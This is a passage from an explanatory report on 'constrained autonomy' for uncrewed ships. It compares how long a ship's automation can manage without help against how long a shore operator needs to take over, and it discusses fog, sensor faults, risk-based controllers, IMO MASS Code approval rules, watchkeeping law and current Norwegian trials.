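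Slowing down also delays the ship. Forty miles of fog take three hours and 20 minutes to cross at 12 knots and ten hours at 4 knots. For many owners, keeping someone at the controls for a little over three hours will be cheaper than delaying a ship by nearly seven. Slowing down therefore makes most sense during the minutes before the operator is ready.

### One fog, several problems

Fog that shortens T_DL can also lengthen T_MR, because an operator ashore whose cameras show only grey has to work out the situation from radar and AIS. If this adds one minute to the two the operator normally needs, the 3.5 minutes gained by slowing to 4 knots leave only half a minute to spare.

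Stopping is also a weaker fallback in poor visibility. In the earlier example, the ship had to begin a full stop seven minutes before the two vessels would meet. When visibility is two miles, the other vessel appears only five minutes before they would meet, so the ship would have to begin stopping before it had detected anything. Once stopped, it would be an obstacle that other crews would see late.

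Safety calculations go badly wrong if they treat late alerts, slow operator responses and failed fallbacks as independent. Suppose each occurs in one call out of 100. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million calls. Now suppose they occur only in fog, which is present during one call in 50. Each then occurs in half of the foggy calls. Even if they are independent within the fog, all three coincide in one foggy call out of eight, or one call in 400 overall.

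Designers should test the alert, the operator and the fallback together in the same bad conditions. Testing the fallback in clear weather and then the operator with a perfect picture of the situation would miss the case that matters most, when the weather is bad and the operator's picture is imperfect.

Fog can also affect several ships at once. Suppose one operator's three ships are in the same fog, each slowed to 4 knots with 3.5 minutes available, and all call together. If each call takes two minutes, the operator is ready for the first ship at minute two, the second at minute four and the third at minute six, so only the first is in time. Even in clear weather, with 11 minutes available, the operator could answer five such calls in a row but not six, the number of ships that MUNIN planned for each operator. These figures assume that each ship needs only two minutes, but in practice the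 operator may have to keep steering the first ship while the others wait.

When the deadlines differ, the order of the calls matters. With deadlines of three, five and nine minutes, the operator can answer all three ships in time by starting with the shortest. In the reverse order, the operator would not reach the most urgent ship until minute six, three minutes too late.

To reduce how often several ships need the same operator at once, a remote operations centre could give each operator ships in different sea areas. A fog bank would then affect only one of that operator's ships, but the operator would have to know several different waters. The centre could also slow some ships so that they reach the fog one after another, or call in more staff when the forecast is poor. None of these measures would help with a satellite failure or a software fault that affected the whole fleet.

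### Faults the system does not notice

All these remedies work only if the automation detects that conditions have changed. If salt builds up on a camera or a radar gradually loses power, the automation may keep using a detection range the ship no longer has. With an assumed range of six miles and a true range of three, it calculates that the operator has 11 minutes to respond when the real figure is 3.5. It will therefore allow an operator who needs ten minutes to respond to leave the bridge.

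The 2024 draft of the MASS Code required a system to detect whether its current state was within its operational design domain. Health monitoring can help with this. According to Rødseth and colleagues, DNV GL's 2018 guideline proposed that ships monitor the condition of their equipment and raise an alarm when something unexpected happens. But a camera can pass every electrical test even when salt on its lens obscures its view.

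The automation can check the detection range of its camera and radar against AIS, which gives the positions of many nearby ships. It can record how far away each ship was when the camera or radar first detected it. If the last few ships were first detected at three miles instead of six, the automation should use three miles in its calculation.

This check is slow. If the share of ships detected by six miles has fallen to 80 per cent, there is still an 11 per cent chance that the next ten will all be detected by that range (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and meeting ten ships could take days in mid-ocean. The check also leaves out boats without AIS, which are often the small ones that are hardest to detect. One cautious solution is for the automation to assume a shorter range if nothing has confirmed the six-mile range for a day, and to keep using it until there is new evidence.

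Software that recognises ships in camera images can also become less reliable while the camera is working normally. Christensen and colleagues review detectors for this problem, which compare new images with those on which the software is known to work and trigger a safety response when they differ too much. Some detectors look for the effects of bad weather on recognition, and others look for unfamiliar scenes, such as one containing the diver's flag discussed earlier. Both kinds can alert the operator to failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but if they are set too sensitively they will also call the operator for harmless changes, such as an unusual sunset.

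### Going back and forth across a limit

Conditions near a limit usually move back and forth across it. If the automation may sail the ship alone only when visibility is above three miles, and visibility varies between 2.8 and 3.2, control could pass between the automation and a person several times an hour. Each handover interrupts that person and creates another chance of confusion about who is steering.

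The simplest solution is to use two limits. The operator takes over when visibility falls to three miles, and the automation may take control back only once visibility has stayed above four miles for, say, 15 minutes. Eriksen and colleagues' collision-avoidance program has separate limits for the same reason. The operator will sometimes stay on duty longer than necessary, but that is safer than handing control back too early.

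Averaging the measurements would also stop the flickering, but it delays the alert. If visibility is falling by half a mile a minute, a five-minute average lags two and a half minutes behind and will still show 4.25 miles when the true figure is three. The automation should react quickly when conditions get worse and use averages only to decide when they have improved.

### Monitoring risk under way

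B ZERO compares each measurement with a limit while the ship is sailing. Researchers at NTNU have developed a different approach, *supervisory risk control*, in which software estimates the overall risk from many measurements and changes how the ship operates. Johansen and Utne tested one such controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022). They first used a structured method to identify how the ship's control decisions could lead to accidents, then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects whose probabilities change as new measurements arrive.

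In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) presented a method for designing and verifying control systems that make risk-based decisions. Their controller weighed risk against operating cost and could change the active machinery, the control mode and the speed. In the case study, it adjusted all three as conditions changed along a route.

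*Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making* describes four ways a control system can use a risk estimate: to make a decision directly, to give an optimisation program a quantity to minimise, to set a constraint, or to mark dangerous areas on a map. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) uses optimisation, converting a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical problem that a computer can solve, but still assumes that human supervisors are needed.

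The NTNU work that comes closest to a response deadline concerns ships that lose propulsion near a coast. *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023) uses weather data and electronic charts to predict the "time to grounding", the time the ship would take to drift ashore. If this is shorter than the time needed to restore power, the ship goes aground. The program repeats the calculation at regular intervals, for example every 30 seconds over the coming hour, then adjusts the route and the choice of engines together, weighing the risk against fuel and delay. Running two engines burns more fuel but lowers the risk, because both have to fail before the ship starts to drift.

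In simulations, the program produced more efficient routes than selected earlier methods, and its routes were closer to those human navigators would choose. It takes the wind and current as given and uses simple models of both, without allowing for nearby land or changing depth. The researchers recommended safety margins for forecast errors.

The method also shows why a risk estimate cannot replace T_DL. The estimate includes how likely a failure is, while T_DL assumes that it will happen. Suppose a ship is one mile off a coast, in a wind that would push it ashore at 3 knots. If its engine fails, the ship will be aground in 20 minutes, and the engineers need 15 minutes to restart the engine, so somebody has to respond within five. If the engine fails only once in 10,000 hours, a risk controller may well accept the situation because an accident is so unlikely. The deadline is still five minutes,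 so an operator who would need ten minutes to respond from bed has to stay up.

The most recent study applies risk monitoring to the choice of route. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, wrote a program that tries out many short, straight steps and joins the best ones into a path. At points along each step, it does the following:

1. A Bayesian network estimates how likely a collision and a grounding are, and how severe each would be on a five-level scale.
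2. The program gives the levels weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and calculates the average weight for each type of accident.
3. It divides each average by 256, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. It combines the two scores into a single risk index, r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding).

The program rejects any step on which the index exceeds 0.15 at even one sampled point. With grounding risk at zero, the index would reach this limit at a 15 per cent probability of a catastrophic collision, or a 60 per cent probability of a critical one, the next level down. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network against accident data, so these figures can be used to rank routes but are not real accident rates.

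A test of the program simulated a 36-metre research vessel entering the Norwegian port of Kristiansund at 3 metres a second. The program had 16.7 seconds to produce each new plan, the time the vessel took to cover 50 metres. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, which allows some 88,000 per plan, enough for a search with about 1,640 points. A system this fast could detect a change and respond well within a one-minute deadline.

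It is less certain that the program would respond correctly. It ignores COLREG, so it might pass another vessel on the forbidden side, and it assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed. The test changed another vessel's position but not the weather. The formula for the combined index also treats collision and grounding as independent, although the network includes causes that they share.

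As printed, the search ends only after it has used its full number of points and found a path to the destination. If fog and traffic left no acceptable path, it would run past its time limit. A ship would need a version that stops in time and calls the operator, as with the 30-second limit suggested earlier for a search among fishing boats.

A ship's response also depends on the risk measure it uses. Gezer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kristensen and others in which different measures led to different operational decisions. In the same fog, one ship could therefore slow down while another with the same sensors carried on.

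Designers could use this kind of planner to calculate a response deadline, T_DL. The planner already estimates when the vessel will reach each point, so it could also calculate how soon the present track leads to an unacceptable risk. If the first such point were 540 metres ahead, the vessel would reach it in three minutes. Subtracting the time needed to turn or stop would give T_DL, which the automation could compare with T_MR. The automation would update T_DL every 17 seconds, using the latest measurements of weather, traffic and equipment.

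## How such systems are approved, tested and used

A ship may rely on a response deadline only after its flag state (the country that registers it) has approved the arrangement. A classification society often does much of the technical checking. The owner has to convince them that the automation can cope everywhere inside its limits, that it detects when the ship is about to leave them, and that the response deadline (T_DL) is longer than the maximum time the operator needs to respond (T_MR).

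### What the owner has to prove

The approver should ask for tests in which several conditions are close to their limits at once, as well as testing each limit separately. Rain, waves and traffic can each leave the operator enough time to respond when they occur separately, but too little when they occur together. If there are ten conditions, and each can be either mild or close to its limit, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A simulator can run them all, but some might not occur at sea for years.

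Instrument errors also affect the limits. If the automation may not sail the ship alone when visibility is below three miles, and its sensor can read half a mile too high, it has to call the operator when the sensor shows three and a half miles. The tests must also cover sensors that send wrong data or none. IMO asks owners to include in their test plans incorrect and unexpected inputs, the order and timing of those inputs, and the ship's reaction to faults.

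An owner can test the response deadline, T_DL, while a crew still keeps the watch. The automation calculates T_DL throughout the trial, but nobody relies on it. Engineers then check whether any situation needed a human sooner than predicted. If the ship meets 500 others in a year and every prediction holds, the 3/n rule used earlier for takeover times rules out only failure rates above 3 in 500, so the automation could still be wrong up to three times a year.

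This trial can't measure T_MR, because the crew are already on the bridge. The owner needs separate drills to measure it, including some in fog, because fog can shorten T_DL and lengthen T_MR at the same time.

The flag state largely determines how much evidence is enough, and it agrees the detailed criteria with the owner. IMO does not set a maximum acceptable probability of a late alert, so two flag states could reach different decisions about identical ships.

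### Fewer situations to test

Rødseth argued in 2018 that limiting what the automation may attempt would leave engineers fewer situations to test. A rough count shows how large the saving can be. Suppose engineers describe each nearby ship by one of 12 bearings, five distances, eight courses and four speeds, giving 1,920 possibilities per ship. If a simulator runs 1,000 encounters a second, testing every combination takes the following time.

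| Nearby ships | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 31 minutes |
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 14 days |
| 4 | 570 billion | 18 years |

With a limit of three nearby ships, the full test takes two weeks. This assumes that the other ships hold their course. If each of the three can also turn to port or starboard at one point in the encounter, there are 27 times as many cases and the test takes a year. A second decision point would multiply the number of cases by 27 again.

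Simulations also leave out conditions the engineers did not model, such as glare that makes the camera miss a white hull. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a ship's first full-scale trial, but does not accept them as a substitute for that trial.

Cases that the automation no longer has to handle go to the operator. Suppose an officer on a conventional ship deals with 500 encounters a year, ten of them difficult. If automation takes over the other 490, the officer gets no routine practice between the difficult ones. The approver also has to judge whether people can handle those ten, and people cannot be tested at 1,000 encounters a second. Showing that fewer than one operator in a thousand will respond late would require 3,000 takeovers, which would take 1,500 hours in a simulator at half an hour each.

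How serious this objection is depends on where the designers set the automation's limits. If the automation calls the operator whenever more than three ships are nearby, the operator might handle 60 encounters a year, most of them ordinary. A more capable system that calls only when it cannot find a safe course might hand over only the ten difficult encounters, with less warning. Expanding the range of conditions the automation handles can therefore make the ship less safe overall, even if the automation passes every test within that range.

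IMO says remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those international rules require of seafarers, additional training in remote operation, and drills for emergencies and system failures. It also wants them to help validate the system in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificate. It does not specify how many takeovers an operator should practise, or how often.

### Moving an approved ship to a new route

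Suppose a flag state has approved the ship that sails between Orkanger and Trondheim, and the owner wants to use it in another fjord. Rødseth and colleagues argued in 2021 that the ship should not need a new approval if the conditions on the new route are a subset of those already approved. If O is the approved state space and N is the set of states that can occur on the new route, the test is

N ⊆ O.

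If waves in the new fjord sometimes exceed the approved two metres, those states lie outside O, and the owner would have to seek approval for them or keep the ship in port when they occur.

The subset test, which checks that the flag state has already approved every state on a new route, is safe only if the approved conditions include how quickly and how often they change. Suppose visibility varies between two and ten miles in two fjords, but fog takes half an hour to form in the approved fjord and five minutes in the new one. The new route would pass the test, yet the operator may get up to 25 minutes less warning. Fog may also form there every week instead of twice a year, so the ship would depend on its operator and its fallback much more often.

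Most of the guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues compared in 2021 tied approval to a named area rather than to a list of variables. This makes it easier to look for local hazards that such a list leaves out, such as a ferry crossing, but it means more work whenever a ship moves to a new area. Later editions of the guidelines may differ.

IMO's approach lies between the two. The owner has to state the geographic area in the *concept of operations*, a document that describes the ship and its intended use. But IMO's template also describes geographical limits through conditions, such as radio coverage and the number of ships within six nautical miles. If a move changes the concept of operations, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state can decide how much work that requires. An owner could use the subset argument to show that little has changed.

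IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre taking on a second ship as a change that may require a new review. This matters for constrained autonomy because a second ship can increase the operator's T_MR even if nothing on the first ship has changed. Software updates can also require an additional survey. If the ship moves to another country's register, its certificate lapses and the new flag state must be satisfied before it issues another.

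### What the MASS Code requires

The adopted Code covers every part of the constrained autonomy scheme, but does not require anyone to calculate a deadline.

| Part of the scheme | What IMO asks for | What constrained autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Each system works within its operational design domain and can detect whether it is inside | An earlier limit that leaves time for the operator to respond |
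| Alert | Alerts when, for example, a critical system exceeds or is about to exceed its domain | A minimum warning time |
| Operator | "Ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control | A value for T_MR |
| Fallback | A planned state that the ship enters on leaving its operational envelope | A starting time based on T_DL |

"Ample time" is as vague here as in COLREG. An owner could meet this requirement by showing that T_DL exceeds T_MR, or could persuade a flag state in some other way.

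IMO's Code is closer to the early 2018 meaning of "constrained", which was a limit on how far a ship could deviate from its plan. Under the Code, the automation follows the route within preset limits and alerts the master if conditions require a departure from the voyage plan. It may not use a changed plan until the master approves it.

The rules on fallback states require owners to assess the risks of each state and to be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. The anchor must be usable remotely or automatically during a fallback. If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, a contingency plan applies.

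When a ship loses its connection, IMO asks for a fallback "when necessary". This wording would let a ship on an empty ocean continue while it still has enough time. The rule is stricter after a security incident, when a ship that loses communication should enter a fallback state and stay there until it has a secure connection again.

For handovers, the Code requires that only one location can control the ship at a time, that the ship and the remote operations centre both show which location has control, and that the ship stays under control throughout the transfer. The gradual handover that Christensen and colleagues tested may not meet the first requirement, because it blends commands from the onboard automation and an operator ashore. A flag state would have to decide whether that requirement applies to automation as well as to people.

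The people responsible for the ship must always be "able and prepared" to take over from its automation. A strict reading rules out a sleeping crew, while a looser one allows a crew that needs 20 minutes to take over, as long as the automation can guarantee to manage without them for longer than that. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that requiring human oversight seems to contradict IMO's definition of autonomous, which involves no human intervention. The adopted text contains both the requirement and the definition. Constrained autonomy could reconcile them, because the automation would need no human for a known time and the human would be ready before it ended.

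### From voluntary to mandatory

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the Code applies to individual functions, even when a crew on board performs the others. A ship with a full bridge crew could therefore come under the Code if somebody ashore runs its engines.

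The Code is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory version: development in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV describes the date of entry into force as the earliest possible and reports that the committee recognised it might have to revisit the timetable.

In the meantime, IMO plans an *experience-building phase*, in which it will collect information from ships that use the Code. In *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), IMO invites governments to the meeting that should decide how this will work. In *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard says it expects that meeting to finalise a framework for submitting and analysing the data and finding where the Code needs changes.

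That framework could help fill the gaps in the evidence on constrained autonomy. The Code already calls for ships to keep records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct what the automation decided. If owners also reported the calculated T_DL at each alert and how long the operator took to respond, IMO could compare the two on working ships. But according to DNV, IMO does not have to complete the experience-building phase before making the Code mandatory, so the binding rules could come before there is much data.

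### May the bridge be left empty?

COLREG Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other suitable means, so that it can fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not say that the lookout must be on board or must be a person, presumably because its drafters in 1972 took both for granted.

Cameras and microphones could arguably provide the sight and hearing needed for a lookout, but the full assessment is harder to automate. Automation that detects a diver's flag but cannot interpret it has not made a full assessment, even if its camera works perfectly. The MASS Code requires ships to comply with COLREG and their navigation systems to maintain "adequate situational awareness", but it does not define when a machine's lookout is good enough.

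The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. An engineer on watch may instead be on call and go to the engine room only when required. The convention therefore already allows engineers much of the flexibility that constrained autonomy would require for bridge officers.

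Under IMO's MASS Code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that an officer ashore can keep the watch. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) describes the use of STCW standards for these centres as a decision "for the present". Under the Code, flag states may consider these standards but do not have to.

The MASS Code allows an empty bridge if somebody is keeping watch ashore. It is less clear whether that person may do other work until an alert sounds, which is how constrained autonomy is meant to work. On conventional ships, STCW requires a lookout to give the task full attention and take on no duties that could interfere with it. The MASS Code calls for an "appropriate and effective" watch, and for duties that keep the watchkeeper attentive. A flag state could decide that automation and an on-call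 operator together meet this standard, but the Code does not establish that they do.

If everyone is asleep, nobody is keeping the watch in the usual sense, and the Code has no specific provision for this. B ZERO's eight hours without a watchkeeper would raise the same problem unless someone was on watch elsewhere. STCW lets flag states authorise trials of automated systems for a limited period, provided they are at least as safe as the normal arrangement. Such a trial could show whether the idea works, but would not make it normal practice.

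The Code also requires the master to be on board if anyone else is. If no one is on board, the master may work from the remote operations centre.

### Who is still on board

The best-known ships intended for autonomous operation still carry crews. *Yara Birkeland* is a Norwegian container ship, and *Marit* and *Therese* are electric cargo ships that the grocery distributor ASKO uses on the Oslofjord. The new Code does not automatically apply to these three ships, because they sail on domestic routes and SOLAS mainly covers international voyages. Norway's maritime authority can approve them under national rules.

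Massterly, a company founded by the technology group Kongsberg and the shipping company Wilhelmsen, supervises ships from shore. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company's project received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two vessels per operator in October. A trial with three vessels began in February 2026. One technician in the remote operations centre worked with the bridge teams aboard all three ships, and said that the conversation with the crews made it work.

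The Chief-to-Shore project moves the chief engineer off the ship. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) describes three ships operating without a chief engineer on board, while one ashore oversees them all. *Marit* was built to sail without a crew, but while it awaited final approval it still had two people on board who could take control. The next goal is to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. Moving the captain last would fit IMO's rule that the captain stays on board while anyone else does.

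Moving the engineer ashore first makes sense, since an engine room is easier to leave unattended than a bridge. But experience with one engineer for three ships is little evidence of whether one navigator could look after three, because these ships still have crews on their bridges. Those crews can see other vessels and act at once, so nobody ashore has to take over navigation.

A 2026 demonstration on the Oslofjord came closer to how constrained autonomy is meant to work. It was part of SEAMLESS, a 26-partner project in which SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing automated cargo services for short sea routes and inland waterways. In normal operation, the screens ashore show only the most important information about several ships. If one ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew ashore and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several have problems at once, another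 crew takes responsibility for some of them.

SINTEF reports that the demonstration showed fleet management to be feasible in real conditions. But SINTEF was the project's technical coordinator, and its account gives no response times, number of alerts or failure rate. The plan for handling several problems at once depends on how quickly the second crew can take over. If that crew needs three minutes to understand a ship it has not been following, T_MR must include those minutes.

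Some smaller vessels already sail with nobody aboard, such as *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that surveys and inspects the seabed. SINTEF describes it as remotely operated, and expects cargo ships to need more independence so that one crew can oversee several. Because an operator controls such a vessel throughout, its use provides evidence about remote control but not about how long automation can safely run unattended.

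No ship is publicly known to calculate its own response deadline (T_DL) and compare it with the time its operator needs (T_MR). Neither SINTEF nor WorkBoat365 mentions such a calculation. Massterly and Kongsberg are working on dashboards with simple "traffic light" indicators for each vessel, which are meant to need little attention. Under constrained autonomy, a green light would have to mean that T_DL is longer than T_MR. If it meant only that the equipment was working, the light could stay green after the ship entered fog and the operator no longer had enough time to respond.
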